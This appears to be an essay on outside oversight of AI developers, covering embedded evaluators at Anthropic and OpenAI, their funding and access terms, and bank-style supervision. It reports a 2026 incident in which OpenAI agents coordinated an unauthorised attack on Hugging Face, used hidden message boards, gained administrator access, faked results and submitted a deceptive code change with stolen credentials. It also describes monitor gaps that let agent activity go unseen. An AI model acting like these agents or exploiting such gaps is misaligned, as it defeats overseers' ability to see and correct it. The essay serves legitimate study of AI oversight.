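OpenAI might prefer to block the forbidden use and leave the rest of the system running. It technically can, because it controls the classifiers, but the contract also permits all lawful uses. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, said that which provision would prevail if the safeguards blocked something lawful depended on wording the public hadn't seen.

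The department apparently wanted to limit such blocking. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract but withdrew the confirmation hours later. Neither side supplied the final version, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's account.

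The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic makes any objection riskier. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges found the designation reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms. The law didn't require the department to show that Anthropic intended harm. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that companies can't keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to such a designation. The officials were asking the court to reconsider, so they had reason to emphasize the danger, but OpenAI's managers would have to consider it before blocking a military project.

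OpenAI would have more leverage if the department couldn't easily replace it. Michael has said he wants several suppliers for this reason, and the department moved most of its classified work off Anthropic in just over six months. If OpenAI ended its contract over a surveillance project, the team could probably continue with another company's model. If that model ran on the department's own machines, the team might have no outside engineer or developer's classifier to avoid.

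## What have outside evaluators inside AI companies done and found?

Inside AI companies, many agents write code, run experiments and take tests long before the public can use the same model. Here the units are a company's research teams, and the overseer is an outsider who wants to know whether the agents are under control.

Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested a model over the internet shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agents' behaviour arose earlier in development. Apollo is a safety research organisation that wants to work inside developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the facts of the case support it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,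 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model. OpenAI says it didn't intend to release that model, so a pre-release test would never have covered it.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and a survey of four companies

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that nobody had known about. Charnock and colleagues call this work the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. METR's account of it is dated 26 March.

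In the same period, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from outside for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR (2025) had planned to judge each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, partly by asking the companies for information. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI.

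METR reported in May that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised the attack on Hugging Face. This wasn't quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but they cooperated in ways nobody had authorised. METR's warning was good, but too general for OpenAI to know where to look.

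A survey of four companies gives a broader view than a visit to one, but companies can't disclose weaknesses they don't know about, and the evaluator at Anthropic found weaknesses of that kind. METR could check the companies' claims about their models by running the models. It had fewer ways to check their claims about monitoring, except at Anthropic, where an employee had separately invited METR in and the report could draw on that visit.

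The terms of the survey also limited what readers could learn. Until a company approved the use of its unpublished information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An overseer with four units would normally want those comparisons most. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though, and METR describes this as an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

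### Two reviews at OpenAI in the same weeks

METR and Redwood Research carried out two pieces of work at OpenAI on overlapping dates in the summer of 2026. CNA describes the monitoring review, which examined how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Wijk and colleagues describe their own Hugging Face inquiry, and the agreement for that inquiry excluded the question of how well the safeguards had worked.

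| | Monitoring review | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| People | One researcher from each organisation | Two from METR and one from Redwood |
| Time | 21 July to 11 August | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August |
| Subject | OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July | What the agents did, why, and how they cooperated |
| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and nine researchers |
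| Published | A broad summary on 22 October | A detailed report on 26 August |
| Redactions | OpenAI could make them, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose them | OpenAI could make them, and the report states whether they mattered |

The monitoring review found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. Repeating the original tests would be the natural way to check the fixes, much as the second set of pollution readings was the check in Gujarat.

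A very small team found unknown weaknesses at both Anthropic and OpenAI within about three weeks. This is the strongest evidence so far in favour of embedded evaluators, but neither exercise had a comparison group. Employees with three free weeks and instructions to attack the same system might have found the same problems. The number of weaknesses found also doesn't show how many remain, just as a count of banned accounts doesn't give a detection rate.

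### A gap in monitoring and a restart

The Hugging Face attack shows that automated monitoring and people on site can both fall short. It began in an evaluation that the monitors of agents' reasoning didn't cover, although OpenAI put unmonitored traffic at less than 0.1%. It's unclear whether that figure included evaluations. If a company's agents did ten million runs a month (an invented figure), 0.1% would be 10,000 unmonitored runs. The attack grew from a message board that about 1,200 agents used.

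OpenAI's staff noticed trouble beforehand. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal store of software packages, and a security investigation began the next day. Staff paused some evaluations and worked on a flaw that had given agents administrator access. They replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July, and OpenAI approved new experiments on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were leaving each other messages in the new store.

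In terms of the four steps from event to action, people saw a problem, recognised at least part of it and acted. This didn't stop the agents from communicating again, and it erased the messages they had left in the old store. As a result, Wijk and colleagues had almost no records from before 7 July. They saw one earlier transcript, which OpenAI supplied at their request.

### What was missing from the records

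OpenAI first gave the evaluators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection had the same weakness as the search OpenAI proposed in the ChatGPT dispute, and the evaluators pointed out that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and gave them another set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The evaluators already had some of these.

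To estimate what was still missing, the evaluators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts of nearly all the relevant agents, but only a bit over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and others had lost material when an agent's working environment was reset. If the estimate means that they traced about 91 of the 100 messages, the true share for the whole board is probably between 84% and 95%.

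Other doubts are harder to quantify. Some agents also communicated through outside services, and the copy of the message board didn't include those messages. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands and results in the transcripts. These were small and obvious tests, but the evaluators acknowledge that skilful faking would be harder to find. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The evaluators saw no successful deletion and think it unlikely that agents altered the record, but they can't rule it out. Codes held outside OpenAI, as in an anchored hash chain, would have made later changes much easier to detect.

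### Reading a thousand very long transcripts

Many of the transcripts contained millions of *tokens*, the fragments of words that models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would total almost a billion words. At 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

The evaluators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI supplied for free. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could process text from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Without that help they could have read far less, so the thoroughness of their independent inquiry depended partly on the company they were investigating.

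The AI readers were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the evaluators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI reader's summary didn't make the deception clear.

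GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, did most of this reading. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying to them, but aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand, but this was difficult because the AI readers had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, the evaluator from Redwood, later wrote that these outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

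Because they were on site, the evaluators could ask the researchers who had assembled the data how they had done it, and could request more when something looked incomplete. An outsider with only the 285 transcripts would have had much less chance of finding the gaps. But the evaluators couldn't run the main model from the attack, which OpenAI had locked away, or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves.

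Their agreement also excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The inquiry examined only one incident, so it can't help settle that claim.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, because outsiders need them to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they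 agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. A company could satisfy the accord while giving evaluators much less access than an employee has.

Anthropic's first outside evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given a six-person team from METR employee-level access. Public accounts from the autumn describe these arrangements but do not yet include any findings.

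Security specialists quoted by Global Security Mag disagreed about how much six people could do. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said the access was the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that access like an employee's also means as many documents as an employee gets, and that the team would spend most of its time keeping up. The team has twice as many people as investigated the Hugging Face attack, but it has to examine a whole company.

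METR couldn't easily send many more people. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Putting teams of six at the five AI developers that signed the accord would take 30 of them, and METR has other work to do.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Under a partnership they announced in December 2025, the two companies also run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, so Accenture might lose more than an evaluation contract if it published a damaging report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Some of those evaluators may compete with Accenture for this work, but the same argument applied to the auditors in Gujarat.

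Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. It said it was funding Accenture because the work was urgent, that there was no settled system for paying evaluators, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. But according to NPR, the two companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict with their other business.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. But it depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and for free computing, and says this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that experts in a small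 field will probably have met the people they assess.

This dependence affected the Hugging Face report. Wijk and colleagues say their judgement during drafting and redaction was influenced by the concern that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't tell which passages would have been different without that concern.

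A company can also limit evaluators by giving them too little time. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed all this publicly.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators on site depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

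Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who tells an evaluator too much may also break a policy on sensitive information. Outsiders don't know what the researchers shared or what their instructions were. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in his newsletter, thezvi, that all three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He has an obvious grievance, and nobody has measured how widespread this fear is. But even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious if they don't know exactly what they are allowed to say. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

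### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must approve the employees they interview |
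| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest *reinforcement learning* run (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) | One training run; the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

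OpenAI and METR had also tentatively agreed to a broader review of monitoring, but hadn't settled its scope. That review would come closest to the purpose Amodei described. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also says Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, although he welcomes the help.

These terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is better evidence than complaints from OpenAI's critics, since Transluce accepted the terms and has reason to keep OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for less.

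The strictest limits are on talking with employees and reading their messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

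Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it (called *attestation*) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this without OpenAI's confirmation if it finds a log with a week's gap, but if the only evidence is the conversation, OpenAI decides. The rule protects the company from errors, because an engineer might have misunderstood what happened, but its greatest effect is on information that only an embedded evaluator would get.

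The agreements give assessors some ways to respond to a refusal. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the right to explain the conditions of its work publicly was an essential part of the agreement. The reviewers of OpenAI's monitoring had accepted weaker terms a few months earlier.

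### Trade secrets

Some of these restrictions come from companies' reasonable fear that an evaluator could learn details of how they train their models, then work at a rival the next year. Charnock and colleagues accept that this risk may be greater on site, where evaluators can come across sensitive information by accident. METR (2026) considers it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for trade secrets before publication.

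Developers can reduce the risk while still giving evaluators access to the evidence. During the monitoring review, OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. On-site work can be safer than remote testing in this respect, because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the premises. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. OpenAI's November protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

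What to publish is harder to settle, because a detail can be both commercially sensitive and important evidence. The evaluators' private report on the Hugging Face attack quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the evaluators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed several quantities and part of one agent's name as intellectual property. Readers can't judge whether a competitor could have used the withheld details.

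Apollo's agreement usefully prevents OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Transluce's agreement bars publication about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Under that rule, the Hugging Face investigators could not have published anything about the model responsible for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

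## How can people on site and logs be combined?

The evaluators who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI used both methods. An organisation with hundreds of units can do the same, using logs to watch most units at once and pick out the few that need a visit. People on site can then check whether the logs are complete, learn what they don't record and watch any unit that keeps no logs.

### What each method adds to the other

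Logs are useful for deciding which units to visit. In the 300-unit example, an overseer who counted the automated monitor's flags by unit would see about 20 a day in each of the three offending units and about two in each of the others. The count doesn't explain the difference, because a unit with unusual but legitimate work could also produce 20 flags. A visitor could often find out whether the work is legitimate by asking what it is for.

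People are better at finding activity that software never checked, because that activity raises no flags. Charnock and colleagues report that METR, an evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic and found that the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code. The label depended on a single setting, and changing it let an agent's activity go unmonitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Because of a bug, the monitors also missed *subagents*, the helpers an agent starts for part of a task.

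Complete records can also give the wrong impression. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) gives an example from banking. Banks must hold capital against credit lines they have committed to provide. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, has heard that some banks now offer formally uncommitted lines while privately assuring customers that they will honour them. Banks don't formally report such lines, so a supervisor has to be inside the bank to spot the practice. An office could similarly describe an AI system's ranking of job applicants as "advisory". The log would show that label, but it might take someone in the office to learn that managers always follow the ranking.

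Once software reads most of the logs, inspectors also have to check the software. Scher studied how countries could verify a ban on certain AI research, and proposed both full-time auditors and AI screening of code. One difficulty is that outside inspectors would need to confirm that the right screening happens whenever it should. A visitor could check this by sending a planted test case from the unit.

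Scher also suggests that organisations regularly submit signed statements of compliance from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions. A head office could ask several employees in each unit to sign a statement that the unit's logs cover all its use of AI. The signatures would prove little by themselves, but a manager who wanted to hide a practice would need several people to go along with it.

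### Ten people and 300 units

Ten monitors who stay in randomly chosen units have about a 10% chance of ever being in one of the three offending units. If the overseer draws ten units at random each week and moves the monitors there, the chance that at least one enters an offending unit within ten weeks is:

1 − (1 − 0.097)¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

Ruling out repeat visits raises this to 71%, and the monitors would reach all 300 units in 30 weeks. But a week in a unit may be too short to learn what normal work looks like there.

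Logs can narrow the search. Suppose 285 units send logs and 15 don't, and the three offenders are all among the 15. If the overseer sends the ten monitors to ten of those units at random, the chance of reaching at least one offender is:

1 − (5 × 4 × 3) / (15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 0.98

The fraction is the chance that all three offenders are among the five units without a monitor. In the second week, five monitors could move to those units, so a monitor would have visited every offending unit.

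| Where the ten monitors go | Chance that at least one enters an offending unit |
|---|---|
| Ten random units, with no moves | 10%, however long they stay |
| Ten random units, drawn again each week for ten weeks | 64% |
| The same, without repeat visits | 71% |
| Ten of the 15 unlogged units for a week, if all three offenders are unlogged | 98% |
| The same, if two offenders are unlogged | 90% |
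| The same, if one offender is unlogged | 67% |
| The same, if no offender is unlogged | 0% |

In the last row, the logs cover all three offenders and the automated monitor would flag 54 of their 60 daily violations, so the zero matters less. This holds only if the logs are complete and the violations look different from ordinary work.

The 98% figure depends mainly on the overseer knowing which units are unlogged. An overseer will easily notice a unit that sends no log. But a unit whose staff do the forbidden work on their phones could still send a normal-looking log, so the overseer would count it among the 285 logged units and not send anyone there.

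It is also easier for a monitor to enter a unit than to catch a violation there. In an unlogged unit, the monitor must watch people work or ask to see their screens. Suppose the monitor still sees 200 interactions a day but recognises only 39% of violations, the rate from the coding study, and that staff cut their violations from 20 a day to five while the monitor is there. The chance that the ten monitors catch at least one violation in a five-day week is then about 82%, if misses are independent of one another.

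The 98% figure also requires all ten people to work as monitors, which leaves nobody to read the flags. The 285 logged units would produce about 570 false flags a day, enough to occupy three reviewers. The other seven people could visit the 15 unlogged units, with an 88% chance of reaching an offender in the first week, and finish by the third week. They could then visit the logged units to check that the logs were complete. At seven units a week, that would take 41 weeks, so within a year they would have visited any unit that hid its violations on phones.

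### Seven choices for evaluators inside a developer

Combining people on site with records takes more negotiation at an AI company, because the company can refuse. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices for a developer and its evaluators. The table gives their recommendations and the main drawbacks or difficulties they describe. *Alignment* here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including when it could deceive them.

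| Choice | Recommendation | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and alignment | Evaluators need scarce expertise and access to very sensitive systems |
| Access | Give evaluators the same systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, and explain any refusal | Trade secrets could leak, and live tests could disrupt work |
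| Length | Keep evaluators there continuously | Both sides must commit staff, and evaluators may grow too close to their hosts |
| Timing | Investigate serious incidents and major changes as they happen | Evaluators may depend on the developer to report them |
| Terms | Agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection | Negotiation takes time, and nobody can foresee every request |
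| Disclosure | Publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | Reports could expose weaknesses that attackers might use |
| Escalation | Report to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body | The employee may play down a finding, and the board may not be independent enough |

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have access to systems, staff and documents together so that they can check each against the others. An evaluator might read in a report that a monitor catches most bad behaviour, ask an engineer when the monitor fails, and then try to make it fail. But the evaluator's presence may lead employees to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't see.

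The case for continuous assessment is that internal systems change quickly, so a finding can soon be out of date. An evaluator who stays can also check that a fix still works. To limit capture, Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having evaluators who work elsewhere review the findings. The second option resembles the back-checks in Gujarat and retains the resident evaluator's knowledge.

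Their proposed scope includes whether flags reach a suitable reviewer in time, which METR apparently didn't test during its visit. METR examined what Anthropic's monitors covered and how easily an agent could fool them, but its account doesn't mention this step. Anthropic has said that it hasn't extensively evaluated the human-review stage, and that it sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many real cases they then miss. A monitor could therefore recognise a problem that a later filter discards before anyone sees it.

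Developers also face legal risks. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A developer that invites evaluators may similarly create evidence for a future lawsuit, a risk its competitors can avoid by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues warn that fewer developers might take part as a result, or that they might allow less access.

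They judge that the benefits substantially outweigh the costs, but estimate neither. The best evidence on cost is OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and "incurred great cost". Preventing one such incident might save enough to pay for many evaluators, but two short engagements aren't enough to estimate how many incidents evaluators would prevent.

### From a report to a stop

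An evaluator who followed these recommendations could take a concern to the company's board but couldn't stop anything. Charnock and colleagues propose later adding reports to government for serious cases where the company's own bodies fail to respond. They expect this to be difficult while assessments remain voluntary.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight amounts to control only when identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to change the outcome, and must answer for failing to act. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

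Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators cites bank supervision as a model. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, bank supervision works because of three features that the plan leaves out:

- **Independent funding.** A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it.
- **A ladder of escalation.** The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance.
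- **A power to act.** The supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend or require the bank to raise more capital.

Their version for AI would pay evaluators from a fund that all participating developers contribute to. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body that doesn't yet exist, with a time limit at each step. A person who doesn't report to the chief executive could stop the developer from starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a *sandbox* (a closed test environment).

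Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to accept all of this in stages. Each company would first publish who can stop a decision, who can override that person, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop one. A contract would come next, and then a law. An honest "we have not yet stopped anything" would count as a good answer at the first stage, because outsiders could at least see that nobody had tested the power.

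Within a single organisation, a ladder is easier to build because the head office already controls the units' access to the AI system. One for the 300 units might look like this (the details are invented):

| Step | Who can take it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the unit to explain | The monitor or reviewer | The concern moves up if there is no good answer in two days |
| Order a correction | The head of oversight | Someone checks the correction after a week |
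| Suspend the task or tool involved | The head of oversight | The unit can appeal to a director within three days |
| Suspend all the unit's access | A director | The board reviews the decision within a week |
| Stop an agent that is causing damage | Any monitor | The stop ends after 24 hours unless the head of oversight extends it |

The emergency stop is separate because an agent could do serious damage before anyone answered the first question. With the milder steps, a unit doesn't lose its whole AI system over a small breach.

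### Testing the claim against banks

The history of American bank supervision supports the argument for a ladder. Under a law of 1863, the federal banking office could close a national bank that broke its rules. But closing a bank over a modest breach could deprive borrowers of credit, so the office sometimes let breaches pass. If a bank took unwise risks without breaking the rules, the office could demand a change but had no legal power to enforce it. Tarullo describes how Congress gradually gave regulators more powers. In 1966 it let them order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove the officials responsible, and in 1978 it added fines.

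The failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank in the spring of 2023 are harder to reconcile with the claim, because American supervisors had independent funding, a ladder and strong powers. Reviews suggest that supervision of the three banks fell short for several years, under leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. Tarullo concludes that supervision is prone to periodic, significant failures even when the people in charge want it to be strong.

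Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA later said that its powers needed strengthening too, so the case may show reluctance to use them, inadequate powers or both.

These failures show that the three features don't guarantee success, but not that supervision is useless. Outsiders usually see how supervisors worked only after a bank fails, and Tarullo warns against judging the whole system by such cases. The studies of closed and relocated regional offices suggest that supervision does restrain banks, but they didn't test which of its features had this effect.

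One of Rosenbacke and colleagues' historical examples counts against the need for independence. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and could expel those that failed the examination. Its authority came from the banks it examined. The pollution trial in Gujarat is better evidence for independent funding, though it tested such funding together with other reforms.

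Tarullo's account suggests that a supervisor also needs a clear standard. Congress never specified how safe supervision should make banks, so people can blame supervisors for almost any failure and dispute almost any intervention. Bank supervisors have detailed rules on capital, but an AI supervisor would have much less agreement to rely on about when a training run is too dangerous to start. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave deciding what evidence would justify a stop to a later stage, although it may be the hardest part of their plan.

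*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) also draws on banking to argue that discovering a risk is different from acting on it. The paper adds that reviewing individual models differs from managing risks that build up across the industry. A team inside each developer could miss a weakness that all the developers share.

### The case against a power to stop

A supervisor will sometimes stop safe work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor reviews 100 planned training runs, two of which are dangerous, and stops 90% of the dangerous runs and 5% of the safe ones. On average, the supervisor would make 1.8 justified stops and 4.9 needless ones, so nearly three in four stops would be mistakes. The power to stop runs is still worth having if preventing one dangerous run matters more than avoiding about three needless delays. Many people would accept that trade to prevent a catastrophe,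 but perhaps not to prevent an embarrassing fault.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose limiting the harm from mistakes with short emergency stops and a fast right of appeal. They would also record and review decisions not to act, since failing to act can also be a mistake. Personal blame can distort these decisions. Surgeons can keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients, and a supervisor who expected blame for disasters but not for delays could similarly order too many stops.

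Developers might also redesign their work to avoid the rules. An early international banking rule did not require banks to hold capital against credit lines of up to one year, and a high percentage of lines then lasted just under a year. If the stop applied only to training runs above a fixed amount of computing, a developer could plan a run just below that amount. Evaluators on site might see why the developer chose that size, but they could stop the run only if their powers covered deliberate avoidance.

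A stop that binds only one company may let its rivals move ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of developers have signed up. This protects the first company to sign, but it could also let one or two reluctant companies delay the whole arrangement.

A supervisor's right to overrule a company is also open to question. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as information gathering combined with discretionary authority. It acknowledges that supervisors could use their discretion arbitrarily, that the burden on companies could grow and that sharing information could create security weaknesses, but concludes that none of these problems defeats the case for supervision. The fuller paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that supervisors sometimes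 have limited accountability but argues that they often use their power effectively.

A short written list of powers would help keep the supervisor out of the company's routine decisions. Tarullo proposes a similar limit for bank supervisors, who, where detailed rules exist, should stop banks from undermining the rules' purpose but shouldn't quietly make the rules stricter. AI has few such rules, so a supervisor appointed by contract would have to make judgements that affect people who never signed the contract. Those judgements would be easier to defend if an elected legislature had set the standard.

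Finally, giving evaluators the power to stop work could leave fewer companies willing to have them. A developer facing a halt to years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers will make supervision a condition of doing business. That could persuade companies that need their money or computing, but Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the law will have to bind unwilling companies.

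### Laws that require outside audits

Illinois's SB 315 already requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. Among other things, that section requires a developer to publish how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against those risks. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had met its legal duties even if an embedded evaluator would find serious gaps in its monitoring.

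Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. This requirement applies to the model more than to the company, so an outsider might test the model thoroughly without learning whether anyone reads the flags from the company's internal agents.

California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers must send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Developers write these summaries themselves, so they are not outside audits, but they could give an embedded evaluator specific claims to check.

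The Illinois and EU provisions, as Charnock and colleagues quote them, require work by outside auditors or evaluators but don't require them to do it on site. An auditor could meet the Illinois wording by reviewing documents remotely, and evaluators could meet the EU wording by testing a model over the internet. The rules for nuclear plants go further and provide for resident inspectors.
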